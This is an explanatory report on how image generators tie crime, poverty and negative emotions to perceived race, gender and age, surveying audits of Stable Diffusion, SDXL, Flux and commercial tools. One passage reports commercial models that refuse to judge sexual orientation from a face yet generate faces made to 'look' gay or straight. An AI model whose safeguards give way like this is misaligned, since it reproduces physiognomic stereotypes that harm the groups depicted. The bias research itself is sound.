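# How Image Generators Associate Crime and Other Negative Traits with Race, Gender and Age

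## How does an image generator decide whom to draw?

An image generator, also called a text-to-image model, produces a picture from a written description, or prompt. Stable Diffusion, which anyone has been able to download since 2022, is a well-known example, and OpenAI and Google build generators into their chat products. Users often ask for a picture of a person but give almost no details about that person. A user who types "a photo of a thief" gets a thief of some particular race, gender and age. Over many requests, the people in the pictures can look very similar. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) asked Stable Diffusion for a hundred photos of the face of "a terrorist" and got brown faces with dark hair and beards, though the prompt didn't mention skin, hair or beards.

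### From prompt to picture

Most of the generators that researchers can open up and inspect are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a captioned picture, compress it into a smaller grid of numbers $z_0$, and mix in random noise. At noise level $t$ the grid is

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is pure noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much picture and how much noise the mixture contains. A neural network receives the noisy grid, the noise level and an encoding $c$ of the caption, and learns to predict the noise. A network that can predict the noise can also remove it, because rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the clean picture:

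$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)}{\alpha_t}$$

Given the prompt "a photo of a thief", an image generator first uses a text encoder to turn the words into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion and its larger successor SDXL use CLIP-type encoders, which learned to match pictures with captions. Some newer models, such as SANA, use a language model instead. The program then generates a grid of random noise that doesn't depend on the prompt. The network predicts the noise in the grid and removes a little of it at each step. Its cross-attention layers connect regions of the emerging picture with words in the prompt, while its self-attention layers connect regions with one another, so that the left half of a face matches the right. A setting called guidance controls how strongly the prompt influences each step. Finally, a decoder expands the grid into a full-size image.

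The thief's appearance forms gradually. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the internal state of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Answers about details stated in the prompt were about equally good at all three steps, but answers about unstated details tended to improve at later steps. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while clothing, hair and colours became much more readable later. A poor answer at step 6 is only weak evidence that a detail does not exist yet, because the language model may have failed to read it.

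*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Görgün, Sammani and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method to measure when a model fixes gender and age. The researchers started five models on a plain prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched partway through to "a realistic photo of an old person", and recorded how late the switch could come and still show up in the image. The models fixed weather, season and style early, and age and gender around the middle. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL fixed ethnicity somewhat later, and accessories typically came last. So when a model draws the thief, it probably fixes the street and light source first, then gender and age, and a cap or an earring near the end.

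### What the prompt leaves open

"A photo of a thief" is an open prompt, meaning one that leaves the person's race, gender and age unstated. Unless the thief is masked or facing away, the generator has to supply these details, because a face in a photograph must have some skin colour and look some age.

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls this filling-in "attribute hallucination" and gives the example of "a doctor" consistently producing a man in a white coat. The label seems a little harsh for any single picture, since a doctor with a visible face has to have some appearance. The complaint is about the consistent pattern, and one picture of a male doctor, or of a Black thief, is not evidence of a pattern. Showing one takes hundreds of pictures from the same prompt.

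In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) investigated where in the network a person's gender is decided when the prompt doesn't specify it. They generated images from "a photo of a person", mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and had a separate classifier label each result as a man or a woman. They then used a simple statistical test to predict that label from the network's internal activity at different layers. The test worked much better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. Their explanation is that cross-attention has no gender word to pass on from the prompt, so the outcome must begin in the random starting noise. In their account, self-attention then combines chance hints, such as a hairstyle in one region and lipstick in another, into one coherent person.

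Zaleska and colleagues tested this by nudging the activity after different layers. They scored gender balance by its distance from a reference distribution, where zero is a perfect match. The unaltered model scored 0.564, which would mean roughly nine images in ten showed one gender if the reference is an even split. Nudging the activity after self-attention layers lowered the score to 0.085, while the same nudge after cross-attention layers lowered it only to 0.365. Self-attention also did better for age and race. This is decent evidence, but it is less clear-cut than it looks, because when they retrained the layers instead, self-attention did better only for gender, and cross-attention did better for age and race.

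The noise can't explain a skew by itself, because it comes from the same random distribution for every prompt. If nine in ten starting grids become men, the reason is what the network learned in training to make of noise, which a later section covers. The word "thief" also carries more associations than "person". Görgün and colleagues found that in SDXL an unusual pairing, such as a female football player or a male cashier, was settled earlier during generation than the usual one, so a user who wants it has to specify it sooner. The word "cashier" apparently tilts the process toward a woman before the prompt mentions gender. "Thief" presumably tilts it too, in which case both the prompt and the noise shape the face.

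Even neutrally worded prompts give lopsided results in recent commercial systems. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) sent four near-synonyms ("a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic") to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. Each model produced 1,600 images. Face-analysis software labelled 96.4% of all the people white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 people Black or Asian. It labelled 93.7% of Gemini's people women and 70.6% of GPT Image's people men, with average ages of about 27 and 32 respectively. The choice of near-synonym also had a large effect that users would be unlikely to expect. GPT Image drew a man 99.2% of the time for "a human being" and 27.5% of the time for "someone".

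These defaults result at least partly from choices in training and design. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that every model in its sample overrepresented people under 40, and that most, including Chinese models, overrepresented people whom software labelled White. The exception was Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, which generated about 90% Asian faces.

### What commercial products add

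When a person asks ChatGPT or a similar product for an image, a language model often rewrites the prompt before it reaches the image model. OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation explains that the chat model revises prompts automatically, and gives an example in which a request for a cat hugging an otter comes back with the added instruction that both animals are "cute and friendly". *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) documents an expansion of "a cab driver" that describes sunlight on "his weathered face", so the language model has chosen the driver's gender before the image model receives the text.

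Products also have filters. OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, has classifiers that can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, and a monitor that checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This report later covers how these filters handle crime prompts.

All this makes commercial results harder to interpret than results from Stable Diffusion. A skew in ChatGPT's pictures could come from the rewriting, from the image model, or from a filter that lets some pictures through more often than others. The image model may also work differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded in the architecture of the chat model GPT-4o, so the layer-by-layer findings above may not apply to it. The products also change quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists ChatGPT Images 2.6, several versions after the GPT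 Image 1.5 that Balestri tested in January.

### Associations in two directions

A stereotyped association is a systematic link in a model's output between a trait and a demographic group. It can run from trait to group or from group to trait, and the two directions are worth distinguishing.

When a user's prompt names a trait, the model supplies the demographic group. Bianchi and colleagues found that the prompts "a thug" and "a person stealing" produced faces with dark skin and stereotypically Black features. The relevant probability is that of the group given the trait word, $P(\text{group} \mid \text{trait})$, which an auditor can estimate by generating many pictures and counting the faces from each group.

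In the group-to-trait direction, the user names a group and the model adds the trait. The same researchers asked for "an Ethiopian man and his car" and got a scene of poverty, which the same prompt with "American" did not produce. Other nationalities or religions might produce menacing images instead. The relevant quantity is now $P(\text{trait} \mid \text{group})$. To measure it, an auditor has to look at the clothes, the expression, the street and the state of the car, because the prompt already specifies the group and counting faces won't help.

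A model can make the association in one direction without making it in the other. It could draw mostly Black men for "a thief" and still draw ordinary Black men when a user asks for "a Black man". The two directions also need different remedies. Varying the people drawn for open prompts doesn't change how the model draws the Ethiopian man, because his prompt specifies his nationality. Asking for the opposite trait may not help either. Bianchi and colleagues found that images could still show poverty after "wealthy" was added to prompts of this kind.

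### Perceived race and gender

A statement such as "the model drew a Black man" describes perceived race and perceived gender, the categories that a viewer or a piece of software assigns from appearance. The person in the picture does not exist, so he has no ancestry or view of his own identity against which to check the label. Race is a social category among real people too, and societies define racial categories differently, but a real person can correct the label.

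A study's results depend on the racial categories it uses. Zaleska and colleagues sorted faces into white, Black, Asian and Indian, while Balestri's results also include Latino Hispanic and Middle Eastern. The bearded men that Stable Diffusion drew for "a terrorist" would count as Middle Eastern in Balestri's categories but have no obvious place in Zaleska's.

A program can measure skin tone and match it to a graded scale, such as the ten-step Monk scale, but skin tone is not the same as race. In Balestri's audit, the people Gemini drew had measurably darker skin than those GPT Image drew, yet the software classified nearly the same share of each group as white (95.9% and 96.9%). Blush, which the models applied more often to women, may explain some of the difference in skin tone. Lighting alone can shift a face's measured tone by more than one step on the Monk scale.

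Perception is still the right thing to measure when studying stereotypes. If viewers see the thief as a Black man, the picture links Black men with theft, regardless of the measured skin colour.

### Representational harm and the face of a criminal

That link is an example of representational harm, the harm of depicting a group in a demeaning or distorted way. Researchers contrast it with allocative harm, where a system denies people a resource such as a job or a loan. The concern here is how thousands of similar pictures, such as pictures of thieves, portray a group. Representational harm also includes leaving a group out, as when 1,600 pictures of "a person" and its synonyms include no one who looks Black. Whether such pictures change what viewers believe or do is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

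Crime prompts add another difficulty because they ask for a face that fits a character. The belief that faces show character is called physiognomy. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, trace it from antiquity to Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century founder of criminal anthropology, who claimed that criminality was biological and that an examiner could diagnose it from physical traits. Nazi officials later used skull measurements, nose shapes and eye colour to sort people into a racial hierarchy. Lombroso's claims have been discredited. No face is correct for a thief, so a generator asked to draw one can rely only on associations.

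Current systems refuse to infer traits from a person's face when a user asks directly, but they use something close to physiognomy when they generate pictures. Datta and colleagues tested this with sexual orientation, using AI-generated faces and two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini. Both models consistently refused to say whether the person in a photo was gay or straight. When asked to make a face of a stated race "look" gay or straight without flags or symbols, Gemini refused at most about 0.1% of requests, and OpenAI's model refused between 17% and 30%, depending on the set of faces. Image classifiers could then tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Datta and colleagues report similar patterns for criminality.

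## Whom do generators draw when asked for a criminal?

Image generators mostly draw darker-skinned men when asked for a criminal, according to six audits that researchers and journalists published between 2022 and 2026. Each audit used open prompts containing a crime word and examined the people in the pictures. However, "criminal" and "terrorist" produce different groups, and some newer models depart from the pattern. All six audits used models that anyone can download, mainly versions of Stable Diffusion, so their results don't show what ChatGPT or Gemini would draw.

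### Early tests of Stable Diffusion

Bianchi and colleagues ran the oldest of these audits in 2022, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They put each description into the template "A photo of the face of ..." and generated 100 images. They got stereotypically Black faces for thugs and thieves, brown, bearded faces for terrorists, and brown faces for "an illegal person". They connect the last result with American ideas about "illegal" Latin American immigrants. Other templates gave similar results.

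The researchers described the results of the crime prompts but gave no percentages. They counted faces for occupations, but for traits they interpreted the pictures and published ten random examples per prompt. Random selection means nobody picked the ten worst pictures, but a reader still can't tell whether 70 or all 100 of the thug images looked Black. The researchers also set out to find striking cases, so their results show that strong associations exist but not how common they are across crime words.

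Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) counted skin types and perceived genders in images made by Stable Diffusion. Reporters generated 300 images for each of the keywords "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist", and 300 for each of 14 jobs. They averaged the skin colour in each face and assigned it to one of six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin. They treated types 4 to 6 as darker skin. A team of reporters labelled perceived gender by eye.

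More than 80% of the inmates had darker skin. The article gives no figure for the terrorists, but describes them as consistently men with dark facial hair, often wearing head coverings. Measuring skin tone alone would miss much of that stereotype, and Bloomberg acknowledged that it had not measured facial hair or religious accessories.

The figure for inmates looks less exceptional next to those for jobs in the same test. Fast-food workers had darker skin in 70% of images and social workers in 68%, while CEOs and lawyers had lighter skin in more than 80%. The model often drew darker-skinned people for some poorly paid jobs, and somewhat more often for "inmate". The result for inmates may therefore partly reflect an association between darker skin and low status, rather than crime specifically.

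### Ten thousand criminals from SDXL

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) later ran a much larger test on SDXL. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, they generated 10,000 images of "a criminal" and 10,000 of "a terrorist". Their prompt began "a photo of a criminal" and then asked for a sharp close-up of someone facing the camera. Software detected each face and classified it by gender and race (Black, White, Asian, Indian, Latinx or Middle Eastern).

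Most of the generated criminals were Black. Among the generated terrorists, Middle Eastern was the most common category, and none of the images showed a White person.

The researchers chart these results rather than listing exact percentages, but they print the standard deviation of the six racial shares, which is enough to narrow them down. It is 20.1 for "criminal" and 27.9 for "terrorist". If $p_1, \dots, p_6$ are the shares in percent and $s$ is their sample standard deviation, then

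$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i^2 = 5s^2 + \frac{100^2}{6}$$

For "criminal" the sum is about 3,687. Black people were a majority, so their share was between 50% and about 58%, which is what it would be if the other five groups split the remaining images equally. For "terrorist" the sum is about 5,559, and the White share is zero. The Middle Eastern share is between about 67%, if one other group accounts for all the remaining images, and 73%, if four groups split them equally.

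For comparison, 47% of the people SDXL drew for "a photo of a person" were White and 33% were Black. That prompt lacks the instructions about a close-up headshot, so it differs by more than the word "criminal". But AlDahoul and colleagues also tested "parent" and "sibling" with the full template, and those prompts produced mostly White people, so the change comes from the word "criminal" and not from the request for a headshot.

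Still, "criminal" is far from the word that SDXL ties most closely to Black faces. With the same template, 87.5% of security guards were Black, as were 57% of soldiers, 53% of janitors and 52% of musicians. The Black majority for "criminal" is a stereotyped association made damaging by the word's meaning, but its size is fairly ordinary for this model. The terrorist result is more extreme because the group SDXL draws most often by default is completely absent.

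With 10,000 images, random variation accounts for about one percentage point at most, so the main source of error is the classifier. On SDXL pictures made from prompts that named a race, it identified that race 88% of the time, compared with 78% on real photographs. It had particular trouble with Latinx faces. It also classified 23% of SDXL's doctors and 14% of its journalists as Middle Eastern. Those shares seem high, and the classifier may be mislabeling people with dark beards. If so, it would inflate the Middle Eastern share for "terrorist" too. But its errors would have to be very lopsided to miss every White face in 10,000 pictures.

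### Different models, different answers

Two audits in 2025 compared several models on the same prompts, so readers can see whether the associations are common across image generators or limited to particular ones.

Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, a newer model from the company Black Forest Labs. They generated about 50 images per topic with each model, covering 160 topics, and had people label perceived race, gender and age. One prompt asked for a photo of a "terrorist" person. The two models gave noticeably different results:

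| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flux-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 98% | 67% |
| White | 0% | 33% |
| Black | 2% | 0% |
| Male | 100% | 100% |
| Adult | 56% | 50% |
| Senior | 44% | 50% |

The paper's discussion gives the Middle Eastern share as above 90% for both models, which contradicts its results table. The table is probably more reliable, since it gives a full breakdown. With only about 50 images, the White share for Flux-1 could plausibly be between 20% and 46%, but the gap between the two models is too large to attribute to chance.

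When asked for a "terrorist", Flux-1 and SDXL draw Middle Eastern people about equally often, but SDXL's remaining images show people from other non-White groups, while Flux-1's show White men. This fits Flux-1's general tendency to draw White people, who made up at least 88% of its images for both high-income and low-income jobs. The word "terrorist" evidently overrides that tendency most of the time.

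The two models also differed on violence. Porikli and Porikli compared "negative" actions, such as fighting, with "positive" ones, such as studying. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of Black people rose from 16% for positive actions to 45% for negative ones. In Flux-1, it fell slightly, from 18% to 15%. Fighting isn't necessarily a crime, but in this test only the older model associated Black people with violence.

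They also collected 8,000 pictures from Google Image Search using the same prompts. Race differed much less between positive and negative prompts in these pictures than in the generated ones, although the results for negative actions, attributes and emotions still leaned male. They report no Google result for "terrorist", so it is unclear whether an image search would also have returned bearded men.

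Schneider and Hagendorff (2025), in *Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models*, tested ten Stable Diffusion models, the five most downloaded from each of the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civit AI as of June 2024. Many of the models people use are versions that hobbyists have trained further, so this sample is closer to everyday use than a test of the original releases. The researchers ran each prompt 20 times per model, including some that asked for gang violence, and used a program called DeepFace to label race.

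Across all ten models, DeepFace labelled 24.5% of the people in the gang-violence images Black. Schneider and Hagendorff describe these prompts as predominantly producing Black people, but a quarter is not a majority. Their better argument is that this is roughly double the share across all their images, which was about 12%. The many sexual images in the full set weaken this comparison by lowering the average, since only about 8% of the people in them were Black. A neutral prompt such as "a person" would have been a better reference point.

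The models also differ widely from one another, which the average doesn't show. Stable Diffusion 3, the newest of the ten, drew White people in 48% of its gang-violence images and Black people in 0.42%. This is the clearest result in the opposite direction in any of the six audits, though almost never drawing a Black person in a gang is also a strong skew. Results for one version of Stable Diffusion therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next.

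### Six words for an offender

Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) also studied SDXL in *GLEaN*, but with a different method. They generated at least 1,000 images for each of 40 short prompts, including six for people involved in crime or punishment. Software discarded faces that were turned or tilted too far, then rotated and scaled the rest so that the eyes lined up. For each pixel, the program took the median colour across the aligned images. This produced one composite portrait per prompt, so a viewer can compare the model's typical "felon" with its typical "doctor" at a glance.

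They also measured the individual images behind each composite. They matched skin colour to the Monk scale, where 1 is lightest and 10 is darkest, and used CLIP to label gender. A separate program estimated how angry each composite looked. The table shows their six crime prompts, followed by four others for comparison.

| Prompt | Images labelled male | Average Monk skin tone | Anger score of composite |
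|---|---|---|---|
| A convict | 97% | 8.7 | 14% |
| A gang member | 98% | 8.4 | 57% |
| A prisoner | 95% | 8.0 | 91% |
| An inmate | 96% | 8.0 | 57% |
| A felon | 98% | 7.8 | 80% |
| A drug dealer | 98% | 7.6 | 67% |
| A deportee | 94% | 8.7 | 49% |
| A farmer | 97% | 6.6 | 0% |
| A banker | 97% | 5.8 | 13% |
| A doctor | 91% | 5.3 | 18% |

All six crime prompts produced darker skin than any white-collar job, and convicts averaged more than three steps darker than doctors on a ten-step scale. Ding and colleagues sorted their 40 prompts into five social groups (white-collar, blue-collar, marginalized, criminal and benevolent) and found that group membership explained 59% of the variation in skin tone. Some prompts without crime words also produced dark skin. "A deportee" was slightly darker than "a convict", and "a refugee" and "a homeless person" both averaged 8.2.

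Lighting may account for part of the gap, since pictures of convicts probably contain more dim rooms and hard shadows than pictures of doctors. The average also doesn't show the spread, so a score of 8 could come from a thousand similar faces or from a mixture of very dark and fairly light ones. The researchers point out that the composites have the same limitation.

The two SDXL audits seem to conflict on security guards. AlDahoul and colleagues found that 87.5% of SDXL's security guards were Black, but in the GLEaN data security guards have an average tone of 6.4, lighter than activists, volunteers or astronauts. The two teams used different prompt wording and different settings, including a stronger guidance setting in GLEaN, so the model may have drawn different people. Alternatively, the skin-tone measure and the race classifier may give conflicting results for the same kind of face.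 Either way, an exact figure for "a felon" or "a criminal" depends on choices unrelated to the crime word. The broad ranking is more trustworthy, because Bloomberg, using an earlier model and a different skin scale, also found darker skin for inmates than for lawyers.

Only five of the 40 composites scored above 50% for anger, and all five came from crime prompts. Ding and colleagues report that the software tended to rate darker composites as angrier, and suggest that the model has learned an emotional stereotype along with a racial one. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence. Crime words imply menace and also produce dark skin, which would create a correlation across the 40 prompts even if the model never made a Black doctor look angrier than a White one. The software may also be biased toward rating darker faces as angrier. A better test would compare the expressions of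 lighter and darker people generated from the same prompt.

### Gender and age

The audits differ in which characteristics they measured for crime prompts, and age has received by far the least attention.

| Audit | Race or skin tone | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Race, described in words | Described in words | No |
| Bloomberg | Skin tone | Yes | No |
| AlDahoul and colleagues | Race | Yes | No |
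| Porikli and Porikli | Race | Yes | Yes |
| Schneider and Hagendorff | Race | No | No |
| Ding and colleagues | Skin tone | Yes | No |

Generators asked for a criminal nearly always draw a man. Every terrorist in the *Hidden Bias* test was male, in both models, and the six GLEaN crime prompts produced between 95% and 98% men. But SDXL draws men for most roles, apart from a few such as nurse and receptionist. In the same GLEaN data, bankers, farmers and janitors were 97% male, and politicians 96%. A crime word could hardly raise shares that high, so the crime results are weak evidence that SDXL associates crime specifically with men.

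The comparison of actions in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is more informative, because men made up only about half (53%) of the people in images of positive actions. In images of negative actions, they made up 87%. This suggests that the model associates men with bad behaviour, beyond a general tendency to draw men. The difference was smaller in Flux-1, where the share of men rose from 53% to 68%.

The age results come from a single crime prompt, for terrorists. Porikli and Porikli's labellers judged 44% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's terrorists to be seniors, which doesn't match the familiar image of a young militant. But the terrorists were young compared with the people the model drew for other political words, since 74% of its democrats and republicans and all of its fascists were seniors. The "young" category covers only people up to early adolescence, so a man of 20 and a man of 50 could both count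 as adults.

None of the six audits reports ages for "criminal", "thug", "thief" or "gang member", so it is still unknown whether these generators depict street crime as something young men do. The researchers could easily test this with the images they already have.

### The choice of crime word

The specific word in the prompt affects who appears at least as much as the general idea of crime does. With the same prompt template and classifier, SDXL's images showed a Black majority for "criminal" and a Middle Eastern majority for "terrorist". Stable Diffusion 1.4 made a similar distinction between "thug" and "terrorist". It drew brown faces again for "an illegal person", but they reflected a different ethnic stereotype. An auditor who pooled these prompts into one "crime" category would find many non-White men but miss the separate stereotype attached to each word.

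Even words with nearly the same meaning can give different results. "Convict" and "felon" both describe someone whom a court has found guilty, but the convicts SDXL drew had skin almost a full step darker on the Monk scale than the felons, and the convicts' composite looked far less angry. Perhaps "convict" calls up older or more dramatic pictures than "felon" does, but no audit has tested this.

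The results also depend on which words the audits chose. Most of the prompts concern street crime, prison or terrorism, where American racial stereotypes are strongest. None of the six audits reports a result for a fraudster, an embezzler or a corrupt official. SDXL draws bankers and politicians as fairly light-skinned men, so it might well draw a crooked banker the same way. If so, the model associates particular racial groups with particular kinds of crime, rather than drawing criminals in general as Black. *Hidden Bias* found a hint of this in a related area, where both of its models drew every "fascist" as a White man.

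### Commercial image generators

None of these audits tested GPT Image, Gemini, Midjourney or Grok. Bloomberg chose Stable Diffusion because its underlying model was free and transparent, unlike Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E, and Schneider and Hagendorff list the absence of proprietary systems as a limitation. Such audits don't require access to a model's internals. The GLEaN method uses only finished pictures, so anyone willing to pay for a few thousand images could apply it to a commercial product, provided the product would generate them.

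In studies of commercial models, Balestri used neutral prompts, and Datta and colleagues specified the race of each face, so neither study shows whom these models would draw if asked simply for a criminal.

A product that draws nearly everyone as White may still draw criminals as non-White. Flux-1's tendency to draw people as White by default was almost as strong as the one Balestri measured, yet two-thirds of the terrorists it drew were Middle Eastern. Commercial products may rewrite or refuse crime prompts, so their results could differ from Flux-1's in either direction.

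## Which other negative traits are tied to race, gender and age?

Poverty is the negative trait that image generators link most consistently with dark skin. Prompts for threatening, angry or disgusted people tend to produce older men with lighter skin, so a general association between dark skin and all negative traits can't explain why crime words produce darker faces. When prompts named a group but no trait, one early model often depicted people of particular nationalities as poor, and some newer models made Black girls look older than White girls. Results often differ between models, and much of the evidence about older people comes from small studies.

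### Threatening and unfriendly people

In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) tested whether words about character change who appears in a picture. In October 2022 they gave DALL-E 2, Midjourney v3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts such as "portrait of a threatening person". The adjectives were 16 pairs of opposites from a psychological model of how people judge social groups. Six pairs concerned warmth, including friendly/unfriendly, benevolent/threatening and sincere/dishonest. Each model made 12 images per adjective, and the three researchers labelled the skin colour, gender and age of the people shown.

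Based on surveys of North American stereotypes, the researchers expected the faces for hostile words to be darker, younger and more often male. Only the prediction about men had any support. The table shows how faces for hostile words differed from faces for warm words.

| Model | Skin | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v3 | No significant difference | More men | Older |
| DALL-E 2 | Lighter | No significant difference | Older |
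| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Lighter | More men | Older, but not significantly |

"Threatening" was one of the words that led both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion to produce images of people with lighter skin. OpenAI had already adjusted DALL-E 2 to vary the people it drew for open prompts, which might have affected its results. But Stable Diffusion showed the same pattern, and its developers had taken a hands-off approach.

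Twelve images are too few to show much about any single word, and the significance tests pool all six hostile words. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about skin colour. They call their results preliminary, and other researchers have sometimes reported them backwards. For example, *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) cites the study for the stereotype that light-skinned people are less threatening.

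### Angry, disgusted and fearful people

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* found similar results in a much larger test of eight downloadable models, four Western and four Chinese. Each model made 1,000 faces for "a photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing" and 1,000 more for each of six emotions, which gave 56,000 faces across all eight models. Software labelled each face's gender, race and age.

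Prompts for negative emotions produced more men, White people and middle-aged people than the neutral prompt did. Averaged across the models, the share of faces aged 20 to 39 fell from 80.3% for the neutral prompt to 40.4% for "angry", while the share aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. "Disgusted" raised the White share from 49.0% to 81.4% and cut the Asian share from 26.3% to 2.1%. Men made up about 58% of the neutral faces but roughly 74% of the sad ones and 73% of the fearful ones. People usually stereotype sadness and fear as female, so the models did not simply copy human stereotypes.

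To compare emotions, the researchers used total variation distance. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of category $i$ under two prompts, then

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

A distance of 0 means identical shares and 1 means no overlap. Averaged over gender, race and age, the distance from the neutral prompt was 0.17 for "happy" and 0.48 for "angry". On average, nearly half the angry faces would have to change category to match the neutral distribution.

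A scowl could conceivably cause the software to classify a face as older. The researchers checked this by generating faces of stated ages with each emotion, and found that the software rarely confused young, middle-aged and old people. How much an emotion changed the mix of gender, race and age varied by model. In Hunyuan, the mix for "angry" had almost nothing in common with the neutral mix, while in Kolors the mix barely changed for "fearful".

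The result for skin in *A Friendly Face* might have been due to chance in a small sample, but the emotion study makes that less likely. Both results contrast sharply with those for crime words. The contrast appears even within Stable Diffusion 1.5, where hostile adjectives produced lighter skin, but Porikli and Porikli found that actions such as fighting produced more Black people. Ding and colleagues suggested that SDXL had learned to associate dark skin with anger. If so, the association doesn't seem common across models, at least when the prompt asks for an angry person. However, the emotion study did not include SDXL.

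### Poverty and other stigmas

"Poor" was the exception in Fraser and colleagues' data. All three models tended to draw a man with darker skin for it, and it was the only adjective for which Midjourney had a strong tendency to do so. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion also drew some of their oldest faces for "poor".

*Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) tested whether the same happens with other things that lower a person's social standing. The researchers used a list of 93 stigmatized identities from psychology, ranging from psoriasis and divorce to homelessness and gang membership. Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL each made 50 images per identity, plus 50 of "a person" with no stigma mentioned. Every prompt asked for daylight and a neutral background to limit the effect of lighting. The researchers then measured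 the skin's lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

| Prompts | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stigma | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Average of all 93 identities | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 |
| Working class or poor | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 |
| Ethnic groups | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| Drug use | 66.9 | 61.9 | 57.5 |
| Mental illness | 68.8 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Disability | 69.7 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
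| Less than a high school education | 70.3 | 60.2 | 63.3 |

People with stigmatized identities became 13.5% darker between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, but most of that change was general, since the person with no stigma also became about 12.8% darker. Wilson and colleagues emphasize the 13.5% figure and conclude that newer versions associate stigma more strongly with dark skin. In XL, however, the average stigmatized person was less than one point darker than the person with no stigma, and people with disabilities or little schooling were lighter.

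SDXL's "working class or poor" person, however, was 20 points darker than its person with no stigma, and not far from the 32.7 it gave for "Black/African American". Manual and service workers were about as light as the person with no stigma, so the word "poor" probably matters more than "working class". This is only one prompt with 50 images, but it is consistent with Fraser and colleagues' result and with the dark skin that Ding and colleagues found for "a homeless person".

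The data are less informative about crime. The list includes people who deal drugs, belong to a gang or have a criminal record, but the published averages combine them with divorced people, teenage parents and others.

### Do stigmatized people look more alike?

Homogenization means depicting members of one group as more alike than members of another. Wilson and colleagues measured it with $\Delta E$, a number for how different two colours look. It is 0 for identical colours and 100 for black and white. People can barely tell two facial skin tones apart when $\Delta E$ is below about 5. For each prompt, they calculated how far the images' skin tones typically were from the average tone for that prompt.

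SDXL drew people with much more uniform skin tones than its predecessors did. From version 1.5 to XL, the average difference in skin tone fell from 8.2 to 4.6 for stigmatized identities and from 8.0 to 4.8 for people with no stigma. SDXL's images also varied less in lightness than three collections of photographs of real faces.

The evidence that stigmatized people look more alike than other people is weaker. Wilson and colleagues report that 65% of SDXL's images of stigmatized people differed less from their prompt's average than the mean for images of people with no stigma. But a few large differences usually pull up a mean of this kind, so more than half of any group's images would normally fall below the group's own mean. The two groups' means differ by only 0.2. In version 1.5, the stigmatized people were slightly more varied than those with no stigma.

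The result for ethnic groups also depends on the version. In versions 1.5 and 2.1, their skin tones were more uniform than those of people with no stigma, but in XL they were slightly more varied (5.0 against 4.8).

### Nationality

Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, looked for the traits that Stable Diffusion 1.4 added when a prompt named a nationality. They started from an existing database of stereotypes about national groups and kept 385 attributes that annotators agreed a picture could show, such as "sombrero" or "poor". They then had the model generate 15 images for each of 135 nationalities, using prompts such as "a photo of" a person of that nationality.

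Annotators saw each image without the nationality. They chose from a list that mixed the group's stereotypical attributes with an equal number of random ones, and marked those they could see. For each nationality the researchers calculated

$$\theta = \frac{\text{likelihood of a stereotypical attribute}}{\text{likelihood of a random attribute}}$$

On average $\theta$ was about 3. It was 27 for Nigerians, and annotators saw "poor" in about half of the images of Bangladeshis.

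Images can be stereotyped without being very offensive. Annotators found stereotypical attributes and no random ones in the images of Swedes and Danes, yet both groups were among the least offensively depicted. The researchers scored offensiveness by combining how often stereotypes appeared with ratings of how offensive each stereotype is. Jordanians, Uruguayans, Gabonese, Laotians and Albanians had the worst scores. Scores were generally worse for people from Africa, South America and South East Asia, though Nepalese people, like Australians and Norwegians, were among the least offensively depicted.

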